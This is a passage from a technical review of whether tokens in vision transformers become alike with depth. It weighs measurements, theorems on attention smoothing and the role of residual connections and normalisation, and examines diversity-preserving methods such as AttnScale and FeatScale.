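In the ImageNet models, tokens usually look less collapsed just after a normalisation than just before it. The difference in cosine similarity is modest, at most 0.17, and Marouani and colleagues likewise found only a slight decrease in similarity between patches. The difference is also in the wrong direction to explain Zhang and Papyan's result, because they measured each layer's output before the next normalisation, where we would expect higher similarity.

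In the CIFAR model, the feed-forward network lowers the cosine by more than attention raises it, which helps explain why that model moves away from collapse.

### A few very long tokens

In the ViT-L row, normalisation leaves the average cosine almost unchanged but raises the effective rank by nearly 18. The likely explanation is that the tokens entering the normalisation have very unequal lengths. Giving them all the same length would raise the effective rank without changing the average cosine, because only the effective rank depends on token length.

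Several recent papers report that in many trained ViTs, a few tokens, called high-norm tokens, grow much longer than the rest. Marouani and colleagues, following Darcet and colleagues, attribute this growth to the network storing information about the whole image in some patch tokens, which displaces information about their own patches. A common remedy is to add registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and can store the whole-image information instead. It is not settled what high-norm tokens contain. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reports that tokens with higher norms carry more information about position, not less.

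Long tokens can make two measures of collapse disagree. Suppose 191 of 196 tokens are identical and the other five are at right angles to them and to each other. The average cosine between tokens is 0.95. If all the tokens have the same length, the ratio of token differences to mean component is 0.23, and both measures indicate near-collapse. If the five are ten times as long as the rest, the average cosine is still 0.95, but the ratio rises to 1.6, which for tokens of equal length would correspond to an average cosine of only 0.27. The ratio alone would then suggest that the tokens are diverse, although 191 of them are identical.

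The opposite error is also possible, as the measurements in Krishna Kumar (2025), *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, illustrate. They appear to show tokens becoming similar only at the very end of the network. In ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L on ImageNet, the average cosine similarity between centred tokens dropped when the network added the position vectors, stayed near zero through the middle layers and rose in the last three or four. Krishna Kumar interprets the middle layers as working with diverse tokens, and the final rise as the formation of the classifier.

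Both interpretations depend on how the tokens were centred. The reported value for ViT-B and ViT-L is −0.005 after the position vectors are added. As shown earlier, subtracting an image's own mean token gives this value for any 196 tokens of equal length. If Krishna Kumar centred them in this way, the values near zero don't show that the tokens were diverse, and the late rise may come from unequal lengths. For example, if 196 tokens are all at right angles to each other and one is a hundred times as long as each of the others, it pulls the mean towards itself. After centring, the other tokens all point partly away from it, and therefore partly in the same direction. This raises the average centred cosine from −0.005 to about 0.20, although no two of the original tokens are alike.

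The late rise is also less uniform than the description suggests. The stretch near zero lasts for 6 of the 12 layers in ViT-S and 14 of the 24 in ViT-L, but for all 12 layers in ViT-B, which leaves little room for a substantial rise in that model.

### Models trained without labels or on captions

Most of these measurements concern supervised classifiers, but many image encoders now in use were trained on unlabelled or captioned images. For DINOv2, Marouani and colleagues found that the similarity between patches is positive and fairly stable from one operation to the next. But they averaged over 1,000 images and all the blocks of a ViT-L, so their result shows the overall level of similarity, not how it changes with depth.

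*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) follows DINOv2 through its layers, but like some of the work from 2021, it compares the layers with each other. It joins all the tokens of an image into one long vector per layer and correlates these vectors across layers. DINOv2 changes more smoothly in its middle layers than a supervised ViT does.

The feature maps of DINOv2-L in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* suggest that depth has a more complicated effect. They begin to deteriorate after the middle blocks, recover for a few blocks and then deteriorate again as artefacts come to dominate. The maps give a visual impression of how well the tokens still reflect the input image, but they don't measure how similar the tokens are to one another.

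In *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) studied encoders trained on captions, measuring the lengths of tokens and the effect of deleting them rather than their cosines. Their experiment is still a useful test of collapse, because tokens that have become identical should be interchangeable. At a chosen block, they kept a random region with about a tenth of the patch tokens, plus the class token and any registers, and ran the rest of the network on these alone. From 1,000 such draws per image, they estimated how much each patch contributed to the predicted class.

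They then computed the share of this contribution that came from outside the box around the object, scaled so that 1 means location makes no difference. If the patch tokens had merged completely, the scaled share should be near 1. After nine of the 12 blocks, it was 0.37 for a DeiT-B, 0.31 for a DINOv3 model, and 0.30 for TIPSv2, which learned from images and captions. Patches on the object still contributed much more than patches elsewhere.

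SigLIP 2, another image–text encoder, was an apparent exception, with a value of 0.89 at the same depth, but this is not good evidence that its patches had become the same. The value was high largely because random deletion usually removed a few high-norm tokens. SigLIP 2 has no class token or registers, and from the sixth block onwards these tokens are among the patches. When Wyatt and colleagues kept the five highest-norm tokens in every draw, the value fell to 0.54 after nine blocks and to 0.36 after six.

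### How far the similarity goes

The deletion experiment rules out complete collapse after nine blocks in the DeiT-B that Wyatt and colleagues tested, but not high cosine similarity between tokens. The last three blocks could be using small differences between tokens that point in nearly the same direction. The result is therefore compatible with Dovonon and colleagues' finding that tokens in a DeiT-B become more similar with depth.

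The first premise is therefore partly right. Tokens do become more alike with depth in several supervised ImageNet models. The evidence is strongest for models with 24 blocks, where the effective rank also falls. For models with 12 blocks, reports range from cosine similarity that rises with depth to similarity that stays low throughout. On CIFAR, many tokens can merge while others remain distinct, and the merged groups already appear in the early layers. These measurements do not establish the block where convergence begins, so the common description of collapse in the "middle and late" layers is more precise than the evidence allows. They also do not show all tokens becoming one vector in a trained ViT with its residual connections intact.

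## Does attention make tokens alike?

The second premise is that tokens grow alike because attention averages them. Most of the relevant proofs are about networks made only of attention. A ViT block also has several heads, a residual connection, layer normalisation and a feed-forward network, so such a proof supports the premise only if its conclusion still holds when these are added.

### Stacks of pure attention

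Dong and colleagues studied a network in which every layer is an attention operation and nothing carries the old tokens past it. Let $s(X)$ be the size of the token differences in their composite norm. After $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, their theorem gives

$$s(X_L) \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\, s(X_0)^{3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt d},$$

where $d$ is the length of a query and $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the weights. For a single layer this is just $s_{\text{new}} \le c\,s^3$. The number of layers sits in the exponent of an exponent, hence the "doubly exponential" in the paper's title.

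The third power comes from how attention computes its weights. Write the tokens as $X = \mathbf 1\bar x^\top + R$, where $R$ holds the token differences. The scores that enter the softmax then split into four terms. Two are constant along each row, so they don't change the softmax, and a third is the same in every row. Only the fourth term, which contains $R$ twice and is of order $R$ squared, makes the rows of attention weights differ. If the tokens are nearly alike, all rows of the attention matrix $A$ are close to one common set of weights $q$, and every position receives nearly the same average. The remaining differences in the output come from multiplying the small deviations of $A$ from $q$ by $R$, which gives the third power, so halving the token differences at the input cuts the bound on those at the output to an eighth.

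The bound depends on the starting size. With $c = 1$ and a starting size of 0.5, it falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and less than a hundred-millionth after three. With a starting size of 2, it rises to 8 and then 512. The bound guarantees convergence only if $s(X_0)$ is below $1/\sqrt c$, which is a demanding condition at the scale of a ViT. If 196 tokens of 768 coordinates have differences of 1 or −1 in every coordinate, the size is $\sqrt{196 \times 768} \approx 388$, and $c$ would have to be below 0.000007. The theorem thus shows that nearly identical tokens become identical extremely fast, but not that tokens which start out distinct become nearly identical. Dong and colleagues call their condition pessimistic because collapse was much more common in their experiments than it predicts.

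Wang and colleagues objected to the proof in the preprint version. The proof approximated an exponential in a way that is valid only if certain score differences are at most 1. It didn't state this assumption, but its authors confirmed it when asked. Some steps also seemed to require matrices without negative entries. One inequality was false in general. Wang and colleagues gave a counterexample with two tokens and attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, in which a quantity that the inequality limits to at most 3 equals 4. A later paper, *How Smoothing is N-simplicial Attention?* (Dussolle and Liò, 2025), states the one-layer bound with an additional factor that depends on the attention weights, which could compensate for a discrepancy of this kind.

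The cubic rate doesn't depend on the disputed inequality. Suppose that, within any row, the entries of the term that is quadratic in $R$ differ by at most $\delta$. Each attention weight is then within a factor $e^{\delta}$ of the corresponding weight in $q$, so differences in the output before the value map are at most $e^{\delta}-1$ times the largest entry of $R$. For small $R$, $\delta$ shrinks with the square of $R$, so this bound shrinks with its cube. The objection therefore affects only the constant $c$, which determines how similar the tokens must already be for this convergence to follow.

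The experiments go further than the theorem. Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and ran them on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The differences between tokens rapidly vanished relative to the size of the tokens, both before and after training. Wang and colleagues did the same to a 12-block DeiT-S and found an exponential decline. But the parts of a trained network have learned to work together, so removing one may make the network behave strangely. Dong and colleagues warn that without residual connections, the feed-forward networks receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

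Dong and colleagues avoided this problem in a small experiment. They trained a single layer to predict the next positions of two points moving along opposite arcs of a circle, then repeatedly fed its predictions back to it, which amounts to a deep network with the same weights in every layer. Without a residual connection or a feed-forward network, the two points drifted together. The drift was clear when the layer's hidden vectors had 32 coordinates and hardly visible when they had 128. They had expected the points to converge more slowly in wider layers, because wider layers tend to start with larger weights.

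### What a low-pass filter does

Wang and colleagues prove that every attention matrix $A$ produced by a softmax is a low-pass filter. They define this using a signal $z$, which holds one coordinate of every token. $A$ is a low-pass filter if repeatedly applying it to $z$ drives the ratio of the token differences to the mean component to zero. The theorem holds for any starting tokens and any size of weights.

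The proof uses only two properties of softmax, that all weights are positive and that each row sums to one. Because each row sums to one, $A$ leaves a constant signal unchanged. The constant signal is therefore an eigenvector of $A$ (a pattern that the matrix only rescales) with eigenvalue (rescaling factor) 1. Because the weights are positive, the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that every other eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in magnitude. When $A$ is applied repeatedly, all the other patterns fade and the constant one remains.

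The two tokens from the beginning have values 0 and 10. With attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for the first token and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, they become 3 and 6, then 3.9 and 4.8, then 4.17 and 4.44. Each step multiplies the gap between them by 0.3, the second eigenvalue of the weight matrix. Both values approach 4.29 rather than the original mean of 5, because the first token receives more of the total attention.

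Wang and colleagues state the result for every signal, which is slightly too strong. Under the same matrix, the signal (3, −4) becomes (0.9, −1.2) and then (0.27, −0.36). The mean and the deviations from it shrink toward zero by the same factor, so the ratio of deviation to mean stays at 7 in magnitude. Such signals are rare, and almost any change to one, however small, makes the result hold.

A more serious limitation is that a ViT computes a new attention matrix in every layer. Wang and colleagues address this with a corollary about products of different attention matrices. Its proof shows that such a product has positive entries and rows that add up to one, so the product is a low-pass filter if applied repeatedly, but a network applies it only once. Even an endless sequence of different matrices does not have to remove the differences between tokens. If two tokens give each other a weight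 of 0.1 in the first layer, 0.01 in the second, 0.001 in the third and so on, the gap between them is multiplied by 0.8, 0.98, 0.998 and so on, and never falls below 78% of its original size. The tokens do converge if no weight ever falls below some fixed positive value, but softmax does not guarantee such a minimum for all inputs.

### One application can increase the differences

Even a low-pass filter may enlarge the token differences the first time one applies it. Take three tokens and the attention matrix

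$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

in which the first two tokens attend to themselves and the third attends to the second. It turns the signal (6, 4, 5) into (6, 4, 4). The differences from the mean were 1, −1 and 0, with a size of 1.41. Afterwards they are 1.33, −0.67 and −0.67, with a size of 1.63. The third token sat exactly at the mean, and attention moved it away. The mean itself fell from 5 to 4.67, so the differences also grew relative to the mean component.

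Softmax never produces an exact zero, but the size still rises to 1.58 if the ones become 0.98 and the zeros 0.01. Applying this matrix repeatedly eventually makes the tokens equal, as the theorem requires, but slowly. The size first falls below its starting value at the fifth application. After twelve applications, one for each layer of ViT-Base, it is still 1.13, or 80% of the original.

This is consistent with the fact that an average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers averaged. Attention's averaging can't increase the range of a coordinate, which is 2 in this example. But the literature uses feature diversity and the ratio, which both add up the squared differences of all tokens, and that sum can rise if tokens move from the middle of the range to its ends. With only two tokens there is no middle, so averaging can never increase their differences.

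The example also refutes a claim by Gao and colleagues. They split the attention matrix by a singular value decomposition, call the resulting values eigenvalues, and state that softmax confines them to the range from 0 to 1. They conclude that attention leaves the mean component intact and weakens every other component. But these values are singular values, which can exceed 1. Eigenvalues determine the effect of applying the same matrix many times, and those of an attention matrix never exceed 1 in magnitude. The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which a single application can lengthen a signal, and for the matrix above it is $\sqrt 2$. For any attention matrix it is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if each column sums to 1, as each row does, which means that every token receives the same total attention.

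Gao and colleagues' measurements are more persuasive than the general claim. They plotted these values for every layer of a trained ViT. From the fourth layer on, almost all of them were close to zero and one was equal to 1. A matrix with such values gives every token nearly the same output. In that network, at least, attention by itself nearly removed the differences between tokens, although the residual connection then added its output to tokens that still differed.

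### How much shrinkage is certain

Wang and colleagues also give a bound for one application, this time including the value matrix $W_V$:

$$\|R_{\text{new}}\|_F \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\|W_V\|_2\,\|R\|_F .$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $\alpha$ is the largest absolute score that enters the softmax, and $\|W_V\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the value matrix can lengthen a vector. If the product of the first two factors stays below some fixed number less than 1 in every layer, the token differences shrink to zero exponentially with depth.

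For the 196 patches of a standard ViT and a largest score of 1, the square-root factor is about 2.7, so shrinkage is guaranteed only if the norm of the value matrix is below 0.37. With a largest score of 2, the factor is 6.5 and the norm must be below 0.15 to guarantee shrinkage. The factor approaches $\sqrt{196} = 14$ as the scores grow, and equals 1 only if all scores are zero, which makes attention a plain average.

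When the factor is above 1, the bound allows the differences to grow, but the actual change may be far smaller. The bound is loose at a score of zero, where plain averaging removes all differences at once but the bound guarantees only that they won't increase. It therefore gives a sufficient condition for smoothing, but there is no particular reason to expect a trained ViT to meet it.

### Heads, residual connection and feed-forward network

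Wang and colleagues extended the same bound to the rest of the block, one part at a time. With $H$ heads, the factor becomes $H\sigma_1\sigma_2$ times the square root, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the largest norms among the heads' value and output matrices. For twelve heads and a largest score of 1, the bound guarantees shrinkage only if $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ is below 0.03. The residual connection adds 1 to the factor, so it always exceeds 1. A feed-forward network multiplies the result by its Lipschitz constant, the greatest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. A residual connection around the network adds 1 to that constant.

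With the residual connection in place, these bounds no longer guarantee smoothing. Wang and colleagues still conclude that dilution of the token differences is "inevitable" as a ViT gets deeper. They argue that heads, residual connections and feed-forward networks amplify the mean component and the token differences "with the same factor" and so can't favour the differences. Their two remedies, AttnScale and FeatScale, therefore amplify the differences separately.

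The bounds don't support the argument, because they limit only the size of the token differences, not the mean component. The argument is also wrong about the operations in general, because a linear map applied identically to every token can still scale some directions more than others. In the earlier example of (10, 1) and (10, −1), dividing the first coordinate by ten shrank only the mean component. The value matrices, the output matrices and the feed-forward network can all do this whenever the mean token and the token differences point in different directions.

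Dong and colleagues explain the effect of the residual connection by tracing the paths through the network. For this analysis they leave out the feed-forward network, so at each layer information either goes through one of the $H$ heads or bypasses attention. The output of an $L$-layer network is then a sum over all possible paths, of which $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ pass through exactly $l$ heads. With 12 layers of 12 heads, one path bypasses every layer, 144 go through a single head, and about nine trillion go through a head in every layer. Long paths quickly lose the differences between tokens, but on this account the short paths prevent collapse, since the one that bypasses every layer delivers the original tokens unchanged.

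Dong and colleagues tested the idea on small six-layer transformers trained to memorise label sequences, sort letters and find the outline of a set of points. They isolated paths of a given length in the trained networks and used only these to make predictions. Paths of length one reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, whereas the longest did little better than guessing. This fits the idea, but short paths would also do better if the networks had learned to put the useful computation there.

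They prove only that, with residual connections, there are infinitely many settings of the weights for which the token differences never shrink, however deep the network. Their example sets all value matrices to zero, so attention contributes nothing. This refutes the idea that collapse is inevitable, but it is a weak counterexample to the view that useful attention makes tokens alike. They left finding a good lower bound for realistic weights as an open problem.

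Dong and colleagues note that a feed-forward network with a larger Lipschitz constant can pull similar tokens further apart and so slow the collapse, but they warn that this makes a model less robust to perturbations of its input. The same network processes each token of a perturbed image, and it may enlarge the distance between the clean and perturbed versions of a token just as it enlarges the distance between two tokens of the same image. Because a Lipschitz constant describes only the worst case, this does not prove that diverse tokens make a ViT easier to fool. It does show that keeping tokens apart and resisting perturbations can place conflicting demands on the weights.

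### When attention subtracts the average

Whether attention smooths in the presence of a residual connection depends on the sign of its contribution. Dovonon and colleagues worked this out for the update

$$X_{\ell} = X_{\ell-1} + A X_{\ell-1} W ,$$

in which $W$ is the product of the value matrix and the output projection. Suppose the tokens follow a pattern across positions that is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_A$, and lie along a direction that is an eigenvector of $W$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_W$. The layer then multiplies them by

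$$1 + \lambda_W \lambda_A .$$

If the two matrices have enough eigenvectors, any table of tokens is a sum of such modes, and in a deep network the mode with the largest factor dominates. The mean component corresponds to $\lambda_A = 1$, and all other eigenvalues of $A$ are smaller in magnitude.

A two-token example shows the consequences. If each token attends to itself with weight 0.6 and to the other with weight 0.4, the eigenvalues of $A$ are 1 for the mean and 0.2 for the difference. If $W$ multiplies every vector by 0.5, the mean component grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer and the difference by 1.1. If $W$ multiplies every vector by −0.5 instead, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows both cases, starting with the two components equal in size.

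| Layers | Mean, $\lambda_W = 0.5$ | Differences | Ratio | Mean, $\lambda_W = -0.5$ | Differences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 1.77 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.53 | 34 |
| 12 | 129.7 | 3.14 | 0.024 | 0.0002 | 0.28 | 1,157 |

With the positive eigenvalue, the tokens (1, 1) and (1, −1), which start at right angles, end as roughly (129.7, 3.1) and (129.7, −3.1), with a cosine of 0.999. With the negative eigenvalue, they end up pointing in almost exactly opposite directions. The attention matrix is the same low-pass filter in both cases, but in the second the layer subtracts part of the average computed by attention from the tokens, which removes more of what they share than of their differences.

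Feature diversity alone would be misleading here too, because it triples in the network whose tokens collapse and falls to 28% in the network whose tokens separate.

Without the residual connection, the factors have magnitudes 0.5 and 0.1 for either sign, so the difference loses four fifths of its relative size in every layer. Dovonon and colleagues prove that in their simplified network without a residual connection, the tokens always converge by all three of their definitions. This matches the earlier theorems about pure attention, and their findings differ from those theorems only for the complete block.

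They also prove a general version of the example. If all eigenvalues of $W$ are positive, the mean component dominates in the limit. If all lie between −1 and 0, some other pattern dominates, and the tokens usually converge only in the looser sense described earlier, to multiples of one vector. Real weights have eigenvalues of both signs, and then a single positive one can be enough for the mean component to dominate in the limit. The theorem doesn't establish how close a network of ordinary depth gets to that limit, and convergence can be slow. With an eigenvalue of 0.05, the ratio in the two-token example falls only from 1 to 0.63 in 12 layers.

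This clear result comes from a simplified model, which has one attention head and uses the same $A$ and $W$ in every layer. A ViT computes $A$ afresh from the current tokens and learns different weights for each block. The simplified model also leaves out layer normalisation and the feed-forward network. Dovonon and colleagues explain that with either included, no known formula gives the eigenvalues of the whole update in terms of those of its parts. They also assume that all eigenvalues of $A$ are real, but two are complex if, for example, three tokens each attend mainly to the next in a circle. This doesn't affect the two main cases, which only require every eigenvalue of $A$ except the largest to be smaller than 1 in magnitude.

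### Normalisation and the start of training

Dong and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation "plays no role" in rank collapse. They argue that it can be absorbed into the weights, and that multiplying the table of tokens by a weight matrix never raises its rank. This works if normalisation rescales each coordinate by the same factor for all tokens, as in their formula, but layer normalisation in a ViT shifts and rescales each token by its own amounts. It can't separate tokens that have become identical, but it can strongly change the similarity of tokens that still differ. For example, the tokens (11, 10, 9) and (9, 10, 11) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Normalisation subtracts each token's mean, 10, from its coordinates, which leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions.

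Normalisation can also reverse the effect of attention. It scales each coordinate by a learned weight, which can be negative. In a ViT, normalisation comes before attention and the residual connection bypasses both, so negative weights flip the sign of attention's contribution but not the sign of the tokens it is added to. A layer that would have added an average now subtracts one. Dovonon and colleagues demonstrated this by applying one smoothing and one sharpening layer 128 times to an image. Negative normalisation weights swapped the behaviour of the two layers. In the original transformer, which normalises after the addition, the layers kept their behaviour, although the sharpening one tended to be unstable. They add that Shi and colleagues (2022) had traced oversmoothing in language models to the parameters of layer normalisation, in an analysis that seems to imply that oversmoothing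 would not occur without layer normalisation.

The start of training is a special case. Random queries and keys with small weights give almost equal scores, so attention is close to a plain average. According to Dovonon and colleagues, Noci and colleagues (2022) assumed this and argued that tokens then converge despite the residual connection, unless that connection is suitably scaled. The tokens converge because a plain average has an eigenvalue of 1 for the mean component and 0 for everything else, so attention leaves the token differences untouched and changes only the mean. If each layer adds a random contribution about as long as the mean token itself, the squared length of the mean token doubles on average in every layer. After 12 layers, the mean token is about 64 times as long, and the ratio of the token differences to the mean has fallen to about a sixty-fourth. Dividing each contribution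 by $\sqrt{12}$ reduces the growth to a factor of 1.6.

In this calculation, the tokens become alike because their mean component outgrows their differences. Attention removes nothing from those differences, so a later map could still undo the effect. The calculation also describes an untrained network. Training changes both the attention matrices and the weights that determine whether a layer adds or subtracts its average.

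### Attention among more than two tokens

Collapse could be specific to attention between pairs of tokens. Dussolle and Liò examined a generalisation, N-simplicial attention, which scores larger groups of tokens. Ordinary attention is the case $N = 1$. For $N = 2$, the network computes a score for every triple of tokens, and the output at one position is a weighted average, over all pairs of tokens, of the product of each pair's value vectors.

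Without a residual connection, this form of attention obeys the same kind of bound. The differences between tokens after a layer are at most a constant times the cube of the differences before it. For $N > 1$, the constant also grows with the overall size of the tokens, to the power $2(N-1)$, so the guarantee is weaker for larger tokens. The basic reason for the collapse is also the same. If all tokens are identical, so are all groups of tokens, and every position receives the same output. For attention with a mask, which lets each token see only some of the others, Dussolle and Liò prove a slower, exponential convergence under additional assumptions on the size of the tokens and weights.

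They also note that making the method faster conflicts with avoiding collapse. Computing scores for all triples takes time that grows with the cube of the number of tokens, and earlier work showed that one can avoid this only if the tokens and weights are small, which are also the conditions under which the collapse theorem applies. They then derive an upper limit on how strongly a layer can magnify small changes to its input, which depends on the greatest length of a token and on the norms of the weight matrices. Normalisation controls the length, so they expect the weights to determine how much a layer smooths. They consider only the size of the weights and not their signs, but this matches the conclusion of Dovonon and colleagues that the weights are decisive. They advise keeping the residual connections and normalisation that ordinary transformers have.

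### The operations inside trained networks

In theory, whether attention makes tokens alike depends on the weights, so the premise has to be tested on trained models. Besides the changes in cosine and effective rank given earlier, Dovonon and colleagues recorded how much each kind of operation changes the ratio. A negative number means the operation makes tokens more alike.

| Model | Layer normalisation | Attention | Feed-forward network |
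|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | +0.157 | −0.535 | +0.061 |
| DeiT-B | +0.338 | −0.961 | +0.258 |
| ViT-L | −0.364 | +0.008 | +0.624 |
| DeiT3-L | +0.811 | −1.012 | −0.604 |
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR-100) | −0.073 | −0.165 | +0.425 |

Attention lowers the ratio in four of the five models and leaves it almost unchanged in ViT-L, where normalisation lowers it instead. The feed-forward network raises the ratio in every model except DeiT3-L. Attention also raises the average cosine in all five models, which is also consistent with it making tokens more alike. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 12-block ViT, where attention weakened the differences between tokens and the residual connection strengthened them again, but they show this for only one image.

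In the earlier figures for the four ImageNet models, however, the feed-forward network reduced effective rank about as much as attention did. Attention is thus the main reason tokens come to share a direction, but attention and the feed-forward network contribute about equally to the loss of independent directions among them.

The eigenvalues of the trained weights fit this account less well. Dovonon and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of $W$ are more often negative in vision models, while in language models they are spread evenly around zero. In the simplified analysis, negative eigenvalues mean that attention subtracts averages and keeps tokens apart, yet attention in the same family of models mostly makes tokens more alike. Positive eigenvalues may outweigh the more numerous negative ones, or negative normalisation weights may reverse their effect.

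Dovonon and colleagues tested the theory by training ViTs whose eigenvalues they forced to lie either between −1 and 0 or between 0 and 1. In the small network trained on CIFAR-100, the constraint worked as predicted. Attention changed the average cosine by +0.040 in the ordinary network, by −0.086 with negative eigenvalues and by +0.052 with positive ones. In a ViT-S trained on ImageNet, the changes were +0.129 in the ordinary network, +0.054 with negative eigenvalues and −0.005 with positive ones, so attention smoothed least in the network that the theory predicts should smooth most. Dovonon and colleagues suggest that negative normalisation weights may be responsible, but they didn't check this by fixing the signs of those weights during training.

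The second premise therefore describes a frequent result of training, not a necessary consequence of the architecture. Attention makes tokens more alike in most of the models that Dovonon and colleagues measured. Gao and colleagues' explanation is that softmax inherently preserves the mean component and weakens everything else, but this applies to attention without a residual connection. In a complete block, a layer that uses the same softmax can make tokens less alike, and no existing theory reliably predicts which effect a trained layer in an ImageNet model will have.

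## Does token similarity do harm?

The third premise implies that convergence among tokens is a defect, and predicts that a network that loses its token differences should perform worse even on ordinary images. Dovonon and colleagues point out that if convergence were simply a defect, it would be hard to explain why transformers work so well. One can test that prediction by changing how similar the tokens become and measuring the effect on accuracy.

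### Methods that keep tokens apart

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification*, measured the average absolute cosine similarity between patch tokens in a DeiT-B with 24 blocks. It rose with depth and exceeded 0.7 after the last block, but showed no obvious increase in ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They suspected that this similarity made deep ViTs unstable to train and kept them from becoming more accurate, so they added three terms to the training loss.

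The cosine loss is the average absolute cosine between the final patch tokens, so training lowers it directly. The contrastive loss is low if a patch's first-layer token matches that patch's final token better than it matches the average of the other final tokens. If all the final tokens were identical, this loss would stay at log 2, or about 0.69. For the mixing loss, Gong and colleagues combine patches from two training images into one picture and train a classifier to predict the label of each patch's source image from that patch's final token.

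Wang and colleagues changed the network instead. Their first method, AttnScale, splits the attention matrix into uniform averaging and a remainder, and rescales the remainder:

$$A' = \tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top + (1+\omega)\left(A - \tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right).$$

Each head in each block learns its own $\omega$, which starts at zero and so leaves attention unchanged at first. In the earlier example with token values 0 and 10, ordinary attention gave outputs of 3 and 6. With $\omega = 1$, the first token's attention weights change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1, and the second token's change from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.7, so the outputs become 1 and 7. With $\omega = 3$, one weight turns negative and the outputs are −3 and 9, which are further apart than the original values. The low-pass theorem then no longer applies, because it requires positive weights.

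FeatScale, their second method, leaves the attention weights alone and acts on the output $Y$ of the whole attention operation. It multiplies the mean component and the token differences by separate factors:

$$Y' = \mathbf 1\bar y^\top\,(I+\mathrm{diag}(s)) + (Y-\mathbf 1\bar y^\top)\,(I+\mathrm{diag}(t)).$$

The vectors $s$ and $t$ hold one learned number for each coordinate, or channel, of the tokens, and also start at zero.

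All these methods raised the ImageNet accuracy of DeiT-S, a small ViT. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent without and with the method.

| Method | 12 blocks | 24 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| AttnScale (2022) | 79.8 → 80.7 | 80.5 → 81.1 |
| FeatScale (2022) | 79.8 → 80.9 | 80.5 → 81.3 |
| Patch-diversity losses (2021) | 80.4 → 81.2 | 80.3 → 82.2 |

*The Principle of Diversity* (2022) also reports that training for diversity improved several kinds of ViT. Its example of the supposed harm is a photograph for which an ordinary ViT produced almost the same token for a patch of human hands and a patch of a dog toy.

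### Diversity or flexibility

The gains are modest, and one baseline, the plain 24-block DeiT-S, is uncertain. Wang and colleagues got 80.5% when they trained it themselves, but they also list a previously reported 81.0%. FeatScale gained 0.3 points over the 81.0% figure, and AttnScale gained 0.1.

If token similarity grows with depth and does harm, methods that reduce it should help deep networks most. As expected, the diversity losses added 1.9 points at 24 blocks and 0.8 at 12, and *The Principle of Diversity* reports larger benefits for deeper models. However, AttnScale and FeatScale helped slightly more at 12 blocks than at 24. Wang and colleagues used different training settings for the two depths, so depth may not be the reason.

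AttnScale and FeatScale may also help by making the network more flexible, regardless of their effect on token diversity. AttnScale adds only 72 learned parameters to a 12-block network with 22 million, too few for size alone to explain its benefit. But even a few parameters can let a network compute something new, such as an attention output outside the range of the values it combines.

The learned values support the diversity explanation. Training could have moved them either way, but FeatScale's factors for the token differences ended up consistently larger than those for the mean component, and the gap widened with depth. The AttnScale weights also amplified the remainder, more strongly in later blocks.

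A simpler method, LayerScale, counts against it. LayerScale multiplies each coordinate by one learned factor, which applies equally to the mean component and the token differences. Wang and colleagues cite a gain of 0.7 points for it, close to the 0.6 to 1.1 points that their own methods added to DeiT-S. Training FeatScale with $s$ and $t$ forced to be equal, using the same recipe, would show how much the separate treatment matters.

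Gong and colleagues' losses don't change the architecture, but they may improve training in ways unrelated to diversity. Their tests on a 24-block DeiT-B suggest this, because the cosine loss, which targets similarity most directly, had the smallest effect. Alone, it raised accuracy from 82.1% to 82.5%, while the mixing loss alone raised it to 82.8%. The contrastive and mixing losses together raised it to 83.3%, and adding the cosine loss to them left accuracy unchanged.

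The mixing loss also does more than encourage diversity. It separates patches from different images, but it trains all the patches from one image to predict the same label. Gong and colleagues note that LV-ViT, a model developed at the same time, used an equivalent loss for a different reason. Gong and colleagues also had to drop two of the usual methods for varying the training images because they were incompatible with the mixing loss, so their model differs from the baseline in more than the added losses.

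The losses also seem to prevent overfitting. When Gong and colleagues left out random erasing, which blanks out parts of the training images, an ordinary 12-block DeiT-B scored 77.5%, while one trained with the losses scored 82.7%. The cosine loss acts on the final patch tokens. If the classifier reads only the class token, it doesn't use those patch tokens, so any benefit must come from the loss's effect on the weights of the earlier layers.

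### Heads that act on token differences

Zhang and Papyan provide the main evidence against the premise. They replaced the attention matrix $A$, which they write as $P$, with $I - A$ in some of the heads of each block. A Laplacian head, as they call the modified version, computes the difference between each token and its attention-weighted average. (The name comes from the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how heat spreads through a network.) Leaving out normalisation, the update is

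$$X_{\text{new}} = X + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{ordinary}} A^{(i)} X W_i + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{Laplacian}} (I - A^{(i)})\, X W_i ,$$

where $W_i$ combines the value and output maps of head $i$.

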